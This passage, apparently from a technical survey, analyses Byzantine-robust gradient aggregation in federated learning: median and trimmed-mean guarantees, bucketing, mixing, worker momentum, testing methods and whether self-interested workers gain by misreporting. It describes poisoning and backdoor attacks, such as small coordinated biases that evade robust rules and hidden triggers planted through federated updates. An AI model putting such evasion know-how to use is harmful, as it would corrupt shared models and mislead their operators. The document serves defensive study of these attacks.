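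A guarantee can also limit where the combined vector lies. Ideally, the vector would be a weighted average of honest reports, but Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, note that guaranteeing this requires f < m/(d + 1), where d is the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters would need more than a million workers for every Byzantine one. They show that a weaker guarantee needs only an honest majority. Under it, the distance from the combined vector to the centre of the smallest ball containing the honest reports can always be kept within √2 times the ball's radius. The ball is larger when honest workers disagree more.

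### A breakdown point below one half

A fixed limit G² is often unrealistic. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from linear regression with one parameter θ and two honest workers, whose gradients are θ and 0. Their average squared distance from the mean is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does. They therefore allow the limit to grow with the honest workers' average gradient:

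average squared distance ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)².

Under this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

f/m < 1/(2 + B²).

For B = 0 this is the familiar limit of one half. For B = 1 it is a third, and for B² = 8 a tenth. Below the limit, the guaranteed excess loss cannot be smaller than

(1/8μ) · G² · f/(m − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is the minimum curvature of the average honest loss. With 10 Byzantine workers among 100, raising B² from 0 to 7 makes this bound eight times as large (own calculation).

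The proof uses three groups of workers. One group of f has a steep loss with its minimum at some point z, another group of f has an equally steep loss with its minimum at 0, and the remaining m − 2f have nearly flat losses. The server cannot determine which steep group is Byzantine. The flat group is certainly honest and may be the largest, but its losses barely affect the honest optimum, which is near z if the group with its minimum at 0 is Byzantine, and at 0 if the other steep group is. B limits how much flatter one honest loss can be than another.

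A designer rarely knows B. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always large enough, where L is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss. If L is ten times μ, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5 percent (own calculation). This figure is cautious because a smaller B may also fit the data.

If the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once, all honest gradients vanish at the same point and G is zero. Honest reports then become more alike as training proceeds, which makes false ones stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the exact optimum in this case, provided B² is less than 1/(60c) divided by the Byzantine share, where c is a constant that depends on the rule. This condition is strict, since with c = 1 and a tenth of the workers Byzantine, B² would have to be below 1/6 (own calculation). They consider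 a common optimum typical of modern networks, but the four clients in the first section don't have one because each preferred a different x.

### Bucketing

Both standard remedies average some reports before applying the rule, so that the rule sees values that are closer together. Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, works as follows:

1. The server shuffles the m reports at random.
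2. It divides them into buckets of s reports each. The last bucket may be smaller.
3. It averages the reports in each bucket.
4. It applies the median or trimmed mean to the bucket averages.

With buckets of size s = 2, the reports 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 form two pairs and one single. The median of the three bucket averages is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 (own calculation). The result is still off by 1 or 4 in any one round, but its expected value is 4, the true mean. Without bucketing, the median would be 0 in every round, so bucketing turns a constant bias into random error, which partly cancels over many rounds. In general, bucketing divides the variance between honest values by s.

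With bucketing, however, one false report spoils a whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can rise by a factor of s. Grouping five reports into three buckets reduces the number of false reports the median can withstand from two to one. In the worst case, f must be less than m/(2s), so for s = 2 fewer than a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine. The trimmed mean must still drop f values from each end of a smaller set. With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, it averages 30 of 50 bucket averages for s = 2 and 5 of 25 for s = 4, and has none left to average for s = 5.

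Karimireddy and colleagues found s = 2 sufficient in most of their tests. In the experiment without attackers, it raised the median's accuracy from 80.4 to 95.6 percent. The main objection, which *Fixing by Mixing* raises, is that the guarantee holds only on average over the shuffles, so an unlucky shuffle can leave the rule highly vulnerable in a given round.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues propose a version without random choices:

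1. For each report, the server finds the m − f reports nearest to it, counting the report itself.
2. It replaces the report with the average of these m − f.
3. It applies the median or trimmed mean to the m new vectors.

With f = 1 in the five-worker example, each 0 becomes the average of 0, 0, 0 and 10, which is 2.5, and each 10 becomes the average of 10, 10, 0 and 0, which is 5. The median rises from 0 to 2.5, and its largest possible error falls from 5 to 2.5. The trimmed mean stays at 3.33 (own calculation).

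Mixing works because the averages for different honest workers draw on mostly the same reports, which brings them close together. A false report can enter an honest worker's average only if it is at least as near to that worker's report as some honest report it displaces, which limits the damage it can do. Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(m − f). This removes the median's main defect, since the new coefficient shrinks in proportion to f/m.

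For the trimmed mean, the theory shows no gain. With ten Byzantine workers among 100, its own guarantee is κ = 0.84 with constants included, while the formula for mixing gives 1.64 (own calculation). *Fixing by Mixing* acknowledges that the trimmed mean already has the best possible order and bases the case for mixing on experiments. In these, 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, trained a digit classifier on very uneven data under five kinds of attack. The table shows the accuracy under the most damaging attack for each method, in percent:

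| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Averaging with no Byzantine workers reached 98.0 percent, so even the best combination fell 19 points short. The results are from 2023 and from a small network, but the differences are large.

Mixing still tolerates any f below m/2, whereas bucketing reduces the number of Byzantine workers the server can tolerate. But mixing takes more computation, about d·m² operations per round compared with d·m for the median. It also needs a value for f, so a server that chose the median to avoid guessing f would have to guess it to use mixing. The more recent *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* learns a weight for each client during training, because equal weights may leave some kinds of data underrepresented once the server has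 excluded suspicious clients. This method also needs a limit on how many clients to exclude.

### When workers drop out

In federated learning, usually only some clients take part in each round. Maric and Abbas (2026) examine how this affects robust aggregation rules, mainly in satellite networks, in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*. The rules' guarantees depend on the Byzantine share among a round's participants, which can exceed the limit in some rounds even if the share among all clients never does.

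If k of N clients take part at random and F of the N are Byzantine, the chance that exactly i of the participants are Byzantine is

C(F, i) · C(N − F, k − i) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and ten random participants per round, the formula gives (own calculation):

| b | Values left to average | Rounds in 1,000 with more than b Byzantine workers |
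|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 262 |
| 2 | 6 | 60 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 (the median) | 2 | 0.7 |

With ten participants per round, an average of one is Byzantine, but b = 1 is still too small in a quarter of rounds. Even with the median, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one round in 1,000 has more Byzantine participants than the rule can tolerate. Larger rounds reduce this risk. Going from ten participants with b = 3 to 20 with b = 6 trims the same share, but lowers the expected number of bad rounds in 1,000 from 8 to 0.4.

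Maric and Abbas stress that a bad round does not necessarily ruin the model, because the damage depends on what the attackers send and how far apart the honest reports are.

Dropout is more harmful when attendance isn't random. Attackers may be online more often than honest clients, or may wait for rounds with few participants. If the ten Byzantine clients always take part and each of the 90 honest ones takes part a tenth of the time, a typical round has ten Byzantine and nine honest workers (own calculation), and no choice of b helps. Maric and Abbas recommend that the server postpone an update until enough clients have reported, adjust the trimming to the size of the round, and limit the weight of clients whose attendance is unusual.

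### Four aircraft operators

With very few workers, there is almost no choice of b. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* simulates four fleet operators who train one network on data from NASA's simulated turbofan engines to predict how long an engine will last and which fault it has. Some operators see only compressor faults, while others see compressor and fan faults. Because of this difference, averaging gained almost nothing over each operator training alone on its 50 engines, even when all four were honest.

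The study then tests five attacks against averaging, the trimmed mean, the median and Krum, a rule that picks the single report closest to its nearest neighbours. When two of the four clients colluded, the trimmed mean and median failed as completely as averaging, and only Krum still worked.

The failure was unavoidable because, with m = 4, the only possible trimming level is b = 1, which makes the trimmed mean the same as the median. If the honest gradients are 1 and 2 and the attackers send −10 and −20, both rules return −4.5, which has the wrong sign (own calculation).

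Krum's success is not very reassuring, since its usual guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 workers for f attackers, or five for a single attacker. It probably worked because the colluders each multiplied their own update by −10, which left their reports further apart than those of the honest pair. If two attackers sent identical reports, the distance between them would be zero, and Krum would pick one of them.

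Another attack planted a hidden trigger, a pattern of sensor values that makes the model miss a failing engine. Under averaging, the attack succeeded 94.9 percent of the time, with no measurable change in accuracy on ordinary data. Giving each operator a separate output layer did not protect against it, but combining those layers with Krum on the shared part of the network reduced the success rate to 2.8 percent and lowered accuracy slightly.

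### Large language models

In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, an October 2026 survey of training across distant sites, Luo, Cai and colleagues call it an open question whether the median and trimmed mean keep their guarantees at the scale of large language models. Their own experiments go up to one billion parameters and test training stability over slow networks, not resistance to attackers. The 72-billion-parameter run described earlier doesn't settle the question either, because it averaged the contributions.

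Existing theory gives some reasons to doubt that median and trimmed-mean aggregation will work for large models. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median holds only when there are more workers than parameters, so it doesn't apply. The coefficients in *Fixing by Mixing* avoid this condition, but they are useful only if honest updates are similar. Large-model systems often let each site take many steps between exchanges to save bandwidth, and Luo and colleagues warn that this lets the copies of the model drift apart, especially when the sites' data differ.

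The small number of sites is another obstacle. The one-billion-parameter run used two workers, and with two workers no rule can tolerate even one Byzantine worker. A smaller run in the same survey used three, which allows b = 1 at most. The system also lets fast sites continue without waiting for slow ones. A median needs several reports at once, so the server would have to hold updates until enough had arrived, and some would come from older versions of the model. Honest reports would then differ even if all sites had the same data.

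## Testing the rule against malicious workers who know it

The guarantees above limit how far false reports can move the combined gradient from the honest average. But training also depends on its direction, because a step against a gradient that points the wrong way raises the loss. When the true gradient is small, a shift within the limit can reverse the direction, so the model can get worse even though the rule meets its guarantee in every round.

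### A small error in the wrong direction

Suppose seven honest workers report −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one coordinate. Their mean is 1, so the server should lower this parameter. Four malicious workers now each report −2. In order, the eleven reports are

−2, −2, −2, −2, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

The median is the sixth value, −1. The trimmed mean with b = 4 drops four reports of −2 and the four largest reports, then averages the remaining −2, −1 and 0, which also gives −1 (own calculation). Under either rule, the server raises the parameter it should lower, even though the malicious workers are a minority and b has the right value. Each false report is identical to an honest one, so a test for outliers would not single out the false reports.

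Both rules still meet their guarantees. The squared error is 4, which equals the honest reports' average squared distance from their mean. With four liars among eleven workers, even the best possible robustness coefficient, f/(m − 2f) = 4/3, allows a squared error of 5.33 (own calculation). Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) note in *GISKARD* that a guarantee of this kind holds whatever the attacker knows or does. But it limits only the aggregate's distance from the honest mean.

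The expected combined gradient stays within 90 degrees of the true gradient if its error is shorter than the true gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* states that the sine of the angle between the two is at most the error's length divided by the true gradient's length. An error half as long as the true gradient can therefore turn the result by at most 30 degrees. Once the error can be longer than the true gradient, there is no limit on the angle. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) describes a related condition, that the standard deviation of the honest gradients be smaller than the true gradient's length times a constant that depends on the rule. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule that fails it may still work. Clients who add random noise to their updates for privacy make the condition harder to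 satisfy, because the noise increases the spread of honest reports.

### Why the risk grows near convergence

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, proved a general result of this kind for the median. They consider the worst case, with one fewer Byzantine worker than honest ones. All honest gradients have the same expected value, and their standard deviation is at least σ in every coordinate. If the true gradient is smaller than

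σ/√(m − f − 1)

in every coordinate, some set of false reports makes the median point uphill on average. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, this threshold is 0.29σ. It is low because the result covers every distribution of the noise. For normally distributed reports the threshold would be 1.67σ (own calculation).

As training approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise from random batches does not. The gradient eventually falls below the threshold, and the model becomes easier to push the wrong way as it improves. Xie and colleagues argue that a limit on distance is not enough to protect training, though they do not dispute the earlier theorems about distance.

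Smaller coalitions can also reverse the gradient, but only closer to the minimum. The table extends the earlier calculation for ten colluders among 100 workers to larger shares of colluders. It gives the largest average shift in one coordinate, measured in standard deviations of one honest worker's report. It assumes many workers, normally distributed honest reports and b = f (own calculation).

| Byzantine share | Median | Trimmed mean |
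|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.09 |

If the true gradient in a coordinate is smaller than the shift, the malicious workers can reverse its sign. For a loss with a single minimum, this stalls training but doesn't make it collapse. With one parameter and curvature λ, the gradient at distance x from the minimum is λx, so the malicious workers can hold the model at the distance where λx equals the shift. This distance is larger when the loss is flatter, which the final error in Yin and colleagues' theorem accounts for because it is proportional to 1/λ. There is no comparable guarantee for neural networks.

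Xie and colleagues also tested the median on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used 25 workers and replaced 12 of them with Byzantine ones after training had made some progress. With the median, training stopped improving even when the 12 workers sent only zeros, as broken machines might.

### What small coordinated biases did in early tests

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) questioned the assumption that an attacker must send extreme values. In their tests, the malicious workers agreed on a bias within the ordinary variation between honest workers and repeated it every round. They did not need to see the honest reports, because they could estimate that variation from their own data. An attacker can therefore do harm without the full knowledge that the standard worst case assumes.

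The main test trained a network of about a million parameters on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about a fifth of them malicious. Without an attack, the network reached 59.6 percent accuracy. The attack reduced accuracy by 28 percent under averaging, 45 percent under a trimmed mean, 66 percent under Krum, and 52 percent under Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming. These must be relative reductions, since accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6. The resulting accuracies are about 43, 33, 20 and 29 percent, respectively (own calculation).

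Averaging did best because it diluted the bias among all 51 workers, whereas the robust rules discarded many of the honest reports that would have offset it. A single extreme report can still control the average, so this result doesn't justify using it. The trimmed mean in this test kept the values nearest the median, whereas the one in this reference drops equal numbers of values from each end. Baruch and colleagues say their analysis is similar for both versions, but they report results only for theirs.

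In a second test, 12 of the 51 workers tried to plant a hidden trigger, a pattern of pixels. Under the trimmed mean, the trigger worked on 80.7 percent of the CIFAR-10 images that contained it, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 59.6 to 55.6 percent. A server that did not know what accuracy to expect would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

### Making honest reports more alike

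The malicious workers in these tests exploited the spread of the honest reports, so one remedy is to reduce that spread by using larger batches, which require more computation per round. Multiplying the batch size by k divides the standard deviation of a gradient by √k. In the eleven-report example, if the honest deviations were pure batch noise, a batch four times as large would halve them. The four malicious workers could then push the output of both rules to zero but no further, and with any batch larger than that, both outputs would have the right sign (own calculation).

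Worker momentum reduces the noise without larger batches. Each worker i keeps a running average vᵢ of its own gradients and reports that instead of its latest gradient:

new vᵢ = (1 − γ)·gᵢ + γ·old vᵢ,

where γ is between 0 and 1. If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance settles at (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times that of a single gradient. For γ = 0.9 this has the same effect as a batch 19 times as large. The honest reports in the example would then lie between 0.31 and 1.69, and the malicious workers could lower the median or trimmed mean only to 0.54, which has the right sign (own calculation).

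Momentum doesn't shrink a bias that a malicious worker repeats in every round, because the average of a constant is the same constant. Such a bias becomes easier to see as the honest reports move closer together. The averaging must happen before the server combines the reports. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) recounts an argument that momentum on the server does not serve the same purpose. The server applies that momentum only after it has taken the median of the noisy reports.

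Momentum also has a drawback, because some of the averaged gradients were computed on earlier versions of the model. Smaller steps keep these old gradients relevant but slow down training. Like larger batches, momentum does not remove differences that come from the workers' data. The usual remedies for those are still bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing.

### Why the server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule can fully overcome this kind of attack if it treats each round separately. In one round, a small bias looks like ordinary noise. Over many rounds the noise cancels out and the bias accumulates, but the server can tell them apart only if it knows which reports came from the same worker. For any rule that ignores this information, including the median and trimmed mean of plain gradients,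 there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss stays at least of order

ασ²/λ,

where α is the Byzantine share, σ² the variance of an honest gradient and λ the curvature. The proof requires the number of Byzantine workers to be at least 4(1 + log t) after t rounds. For 1,000 rounds that means at least 32 (own calculation), so the theorem does not strictly cover small deployments.

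With worker momentum, the average squared length of the true gradient over T rounds is instead of order

√(σ²·(1/m + α)/T),

which goes to zero as training continues. Leaving out constants, a run with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, would need about six times as many rounds as one without attackers to reach the same bound (own calculation). The theorem has several conditions:

- The loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change arbitrarily fast, and bounded from below.
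- Every honest worker's gradient is correct on average and has a variance of at most σ². The honest workers therefore share the same expected gradient.
- The same workers are Byzantine throughout.
- The server uses an aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most a constant times α times the expected squared distance between two honest reports.
- The step size and γ follow a schedule that depends on the smoothness, the variance and the length of training.

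Karimireddy and colleagues say that most existing rules fail the fourth condition. The median fails it because its error remains when α is zero. The later coefficients in *Fixing by Mixing* imply that the trimmed mean satisfies it when b equals the number of Byzantine workers and their share stays clearly below one half. For the median, the same argument still gives an error that vanishes for a fixed α, but more slowly when α is small (own inference).

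In Chen and colleagues' model, the attacker can switch machines between rounds, which violates the third condition. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm, because past reports no longer help to identify the attacker. They suggest registering participants in advance, which is not possible in training runs that anyone may join without approval.

### Other defences that use history

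Karimireddy and colleagues also propose centred clipping, in which the server remembers its last combined vector, moves any new report farther than a radius τ from that vector back to distance τ, and then averages the reports. A malicious worker can still choose a direction but can move the result by at most τ/m in one pass. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved every rule, including the median and trimmed mean, and centred clipping performed best overall. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) objects that the proof for centred clipping requires the server to know the gradients' variance in advance and covers Byzantine shares only up to 1/9.7, or about 10 percent.

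Another approach is to keep a record of each worker's reports and exclude workers whose reports drift away from the others'. Over T rounds, a constant bias accumulates in proportion to T, but random noise only in proportion to √T. A bias of 0.3 standard deviations per round, which is hard to notice in one report, reaches three standard deviations of the accumulated noise after 100 rounds (own calculation). Karimireddy and colleagues recount that one such method from 2018 has guarantees only for convex losses. Another, from 2021, covers neural networks but assumes a hard limit on the noise, which even normally distributed noise violates. Permanently excluding a worker is also risky, because an honest worker with unusual data may have a persistent bias too.

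Recent work builds on averaging before aggregation. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) adds a second layer of momentum and a correction that reduces the variance further. Its proofs assume smooth losses and bounded variance. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies a robust rule to the workers' momenta in Muon, a training method that adjusts the momentum of whole weight matrices before each step.

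### How to test a deployment

The outcome depends on the ratio of the spread among honest gradients to gradient length, so a designer has to test a rule on the actual model, data and batch size. In a test, the designer knows which workers are honest and can measure things the server cannot observe in operation. A useful test has five parts.

1. Run the system with no attackers, once with averaging and once with the chosen rule. The difference is the price of protection. With the median this price can be high even when all workers draw from the same data. In a test with batches of one image, Karimireddy and colleagues found that its accuracy could not exceed 75 percent, the share of the two most common digits.
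2. Let the attacker know the whole defence, including b, the momentum and any bucketing, and search for the reports that do most damage to that particular system. A fixed list of published attacks is a useful minimum. The attacker should also be able to act across rounds, and the test should cover both sabotage and hidden triggers.
3. Vary the Byzantine share from zero to slightly above the level for which the designer set b. This shows whether performance falls gradually or suddenly if the estimate of f is too low. If workers drop out in practice, they should drop out in the test.
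4. Divide the data as the real workers would hold them. An even random split makes honest reports more alike than they would be in a hospital or phone network.
5. Report accuracy without attackers, accuracy under attack and, for hidden triggers, the attack's success rate. The worst result over all attacks matters more than the average, since an attacker can choose.

In every round, the tester should also compare the combined gradient with the average of the honest workers' gradients and record how often the two point in opposite directions. This can reveal a problem before accuracy falls.

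*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* tests much of this list. It uses 200 clients, two datasets, Byzantine shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, two levels of data heterogeneity and five attacks. That makes 80 settings per rule (own calculation), each run five times. Centred clipping, which had done best in the earlier tests with similar workers, diverged under a combined attack when the clients' data differed more. However, none of the attacks adapts to the particular defence.

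### The LiBRA measurements

Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured both rules in *LIBRA* while testing a different defence, which selects clients by comparing their models' outputs. Of the 100 clients, 25 were malicious. In each of 100 rounds, the server drew ten clients, always including two malicious ones. The trimmed mean dropped the four largest and four smallest values, leaving only two to average.

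Two of the attacks planted a trigger of one or nine pixels, and the other two changed the labels of one or four classes of images. Tijani and colleagues tested each attack on three combinations of dataset and network. Their "Attack" column gives the attack's success rate, so a high figure is bad. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on unaltered images in the same attacked run. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three combinations, rounded to whole percentages.

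| Attack | Averaging | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel trigger | 94–100 | 86–96 | 88–100 |
| Nine-pixel trigger | 99–100 | 97–99 | 98–100 |
| Four classes relabelled | 63–65 | 11–20 | 14–21 |
| One class relabelled | 29–75 | 18–22 | 17–26 |

Tijani and colleagues count a rule as holding if the attack succeeds less than 40 percent of the time. They exclude one of the twelve cases because the attack failed there even under averaging. Of the other eleven, the median and trimmed mean each held in all five with changed labels and failed in all six with a trigger. The failures did not show up in accuracy on unaltered images. With the nine-pixel trigger and the smaller CIFAR-10 network, the trimmed mean reached 82.3 percent accuracy, about the same as averaging, while the attack succeeded 99.6 percent of the time.

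A likely reason for the difference is that honest workers have no images with the trigger, so their updates don't correct the small shift the attacker causes in each round, and these shifts can accumulate. When an attacker changes labels instead, updates from honest workers with correctly labelled images counteract the attack.

The median and the trimmed mean differed in accuracy by about three to five points on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, although a median that averages the two middle values would have been identical to this trimmed mean. The tests therefore probably used the lower of the two middle values as the median, which biases every coordinate downwards when only ten clients report (own inference).

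### Passing known attacks is not proof

In the same tests, Krum withstood the attacks in all eleven cases, although its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was only about 70 to 72 percent. In Baruch and colleagues' test, it was the worst of the four rules. A ranking of defences therefore depends heavily on the attacks tested. Tijani and colleagues tested only attacks that alter a worker's training data. They divided the data evenly and did not test an attacker that adapts to the defence. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that arbitrary false reports can harm a model's performance on new data more than altered training data does.

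Earlier defences passed their original tests but later failed against attackers who had studied them. Yin and colleagues tested the median against workers that trained on wrong labels. Xie and colleagues suggest the median withstood this attack because the resulting gradients probably fell on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancelled. Centred clipping with momentum later withstood both attacks from 2019, but *Byzantines can also Learn from History* describes redesigned versions that defeat it.

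A theorem, by contrast, covers every attack its assumptions allow, including ones nobody has thought of. The designer can check those assumptions in the test by measuring how far honest reports differ and how long the true gradient is, especially late in training. If the theorem's error bound is larger than the gradient, an attack that reverses the direction may exist even if every tested attack failed.

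## Checking whether one self-interested worker gains by misreporting

The tests above measured how much damage a malicious worker could do. For a self-interested worker, the designer has to check whether any lie moves the combined gradient closer to what the worker wants. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) ask this about a single user who knows what all the others have submitted and wants the result to be as close as possible to a preferred model.

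The same check works for gradients. We assume that a worker wants the round's combined gradient to be as close as possible, in Euclidean distance, to its own true gradient. We also assume that it knows the other reports, which is the cautious assumption, as it is for malicious workers. If a worker cares about the final model instead, we need a different and harder check.

A worker's menu is the set of results it can produce by changing its own report while the other reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof if reporting truthfully always produces the point on the menu nearest to the worker's true gradient.

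### The median clips each report to an interval

Take a single coordinate and an odd number m of workers. Sort the other workers' reports as y(1) ≤ … ≤ y(m − 1), and let k = (m + 1)/2, so that the median is the k-th smallest of all m values. If the remaining worker reports r, there are three cases:

- If r is below y(k − 1), the median is y(k − 1).
- If r is between y(k − 1) and y(k), the median is r.
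- If r is above y(k), the median is y(k).

The median clips the worker's report r to the interval from y(k − 1) to y(k), and the worker can't move either end because both depend only on the other workers' reports. If the worker reports its true value, the median equals that value when it lies inside the interval and the nearer end when it lies outside. No other report brings the median closer to the true value.

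*The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) gives this standard argument for two coordinates, and it works for any number. The menu is a box, with one interval for each coordinate. A truthful report minimises the distance in every coordinate at once, so it also minimises the Euclidean distance. The coordinate-wise median is therefore strategyproof.

In the earlier example with the reports 0, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the fifth worker could move the median from 3 to 2 by reporting −1000 instead of 10. But if its true value is 10, this takes the median further from what it wants. Whatever it reports, the median stays between 2 and 3, and reporting 10 truthfully already gives 3.

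The proof still holds if the worker cares more about some coordinates than others, since the truth is best in each of them separately. It fails if the harm to the worker from an error in one coordinate depends on the error in another. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 0), and the menu runs from 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and from −1 to 1 in the second. If the worker wants to minimize a² + ab + b², where a and b are the errors in the two coordinates, reporting the truth gives (1, 0) and a value of 4, while reporting (3, 1) gives (1, 1) and a value of 3 (own calculation). Loss functions often link parameters in this way, so the guarantee depends on the assumption about what the worker wants.

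### When the number of workers is even

The proof fails if the median of an even number of reports is defined, as is common, as the average of the two middle values. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with two workers. The first has a true value of 0, and the second reports 1. If the first worker reports truthfully, the median is 0.5. If it reports −1 instead, the median is 0, which matches its true value.

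The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose three workers report 1, 4 and 9, and a fourth has a true value of 5. If the fourth worker reports 5, the result is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, but if it reports 6, the result is 5 (own calculation). When a worker's report is one of the two middle values, changing it moves the result by only half as much, so the worker can compensate by exaggerating.

Song avoids the problem by always taking the lower of the two middle values. This value has a fixed rank, so the clipping proof applies again. In the example, the fourth worker can get any result from 1 to 4, and a truthful report gives 4. The rank has to be fixed in advance. Song warns that the proof doesn't cover rules that use the reports to choose a point between the two middle values, such as averaging them.

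El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe another repair, which they credit to Moulin (1980). The server adds a fictitious report c, chosen before it sees the real ones, and takes the median of the resulting odd number of values. The result is c if c lies between the two middle real reports, and otherwise the middle report nearer to c. With c = 4.5 in the example, a truthful report gives 4.5 and the menu runs from 4 to 4.5. With c = 0 in every coordinate, the server returns the value closest to zero in the range between the two middle reports, which makes the training steps slightly shorter. Always taking the lower middle report would instead push every coordinate downwards.

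The server could also toss a coin to choose between the lower and the upper middle value. Each choice is strategyproof, so a worker does best by reporting truthfully however the coin lands, provided the toss doesn't depend on the reports. The result equals the midpoint on average, which removes the downward bias (own inference). But a worker that cares only about the average over many tosses in effect faces the midpoint again, and can gain by exaggerating as before.

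### The trimmed mean rewards exaggeration

Suppose the other four workers report 0, 2, 3 and 10, the server trims one value from each end, and the fifth worker wants the result to be its true value, 4. If it reports 4, the server drops 0 and 10 and returns (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. If it reports 7, the server drops the same two values and returns (2 + 3 + 7)/3 = 4, so the trimmed mean is not strategyproof.

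For any report r between 0 and 10, the result is (5 + r)/3. The result stays at 1.67 for reports below 0 and at 5 for reports above 10. The table, which I calculated myself, compares the three rules for this worker.

| Rule | Menu | Result of reporting 4 | Best result for the worker | Report that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 to 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 1.67 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
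| Mean | Any number | 3.8 | 4 | 5 |

Under the median, the result is a full unit from the worker's true value, further than it would be under the mean if the worker reported honestly. The median still prevents lying, because no lie brings the result any closer.

### How large the gain can be

The example generalises (own derivation). Let q = m − 2b be the number of values the server averages. With the other m − 1 reports in order, let L be the b-th smallest and H the b-th largest. The server always keeps the q − 1 reports between them. Call their average A. If the worker reports r, the trimmed mean is

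((q − 1)·A + r clipped to the interval from L to H) / q.

The trimmed mean therefore clips the report just as the median does, but then averages it with q − 1 others. The averaging dilutes the worker's report, so the worker has a reason to overstate it. To make the result equal its true value t, it reports

r = A + q·(t − A),

which exaggerates its distance from A by a factor of q. In the example A is 2.5 and q is 3, so a worker with t = 4 reports 2.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 7. This works exactly as long as r stays between L and H.

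If t itself is beyond L or H, the truth already brings the result to the end of the menu, and the worker can't gain by lying. The workers with the most extreme gradients therefore have no reason to exaggerate under a trimmed mean, whereas under the plain mean they have the most to gain. The largest possible gain goes to a worker whose true value is exactly at one end of the menu. It equals

(q − 1)/q² × (the larger of H − A and A − L).

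In the example, this is 2/9 × 7.5 = 1.67 for a worker whose true value is 5 and who reports 10. For the median, q is 1 and the gain is zero.

A larger b brings L and H closer together but leaves fewer values to average, so each has more weight. The table shows the net effect for 101 workers, with the other reports placed at the expected positions of a normal sample. The last two columns are in units of the standard deviation of honest reports (own calculation).

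| b | Values averaged | Width of the menu | Largest gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 81 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 51 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 40 | 21 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 49 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 50 (the median) | 1 | 0.025 | 0 |

Raising b above 25 hardly narrows the range of aggregates a single worker can reach by changing its report. The worker has about as much influence under the median as under a heavily trimmed mean, but it has a reason to misreport only under the trimmed mean.

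The gains are small because there are many workers. With b = 10, a worker whose true value is one standard deviation above the average can move the result only about 0.004 closer to that value by lying, leaving a distance of about 0.98. In a group of five hospitals, the gain can be substantial, as in the example with 0, 2, 3 and 10.

The gain also depends on the gaps between the other reports, which a single outlier can widen. If the report of 10 were 100, the menu would extend to 35, and the largest gain would rise from 1.67 to 21.7. This matters when some workers are malicious and others are self-interested. H is the b-th largest of the other reports, so if b malicious workers all send enormous values, H is enormous too, and a self-interested worker can then move the result almost as far as it likes. To guard against f malicious workers and one self-interested worker, the server needs b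 to be at least f + 1 (own inference).

Keeping the reports secret gives only limited protection against misreporting. A worker has to estimate A to exaggerate by the right amount, but it can guess A reasonably well from the previous round's combined gradient. If its true value is between L and H, it gains by lying whenever the error in its estimate of A is smaller than the distance between its true value and A (own derivation). A worker with unusual data can therefore gain even with a rough estimate.

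### Bucketing and mixing remove the guarantee

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing, the two remedies for disagreement among honest workers, average some reports before the server takes the median. This averaging dilutes each worker's report, so a worker can again gain by exaggerating.

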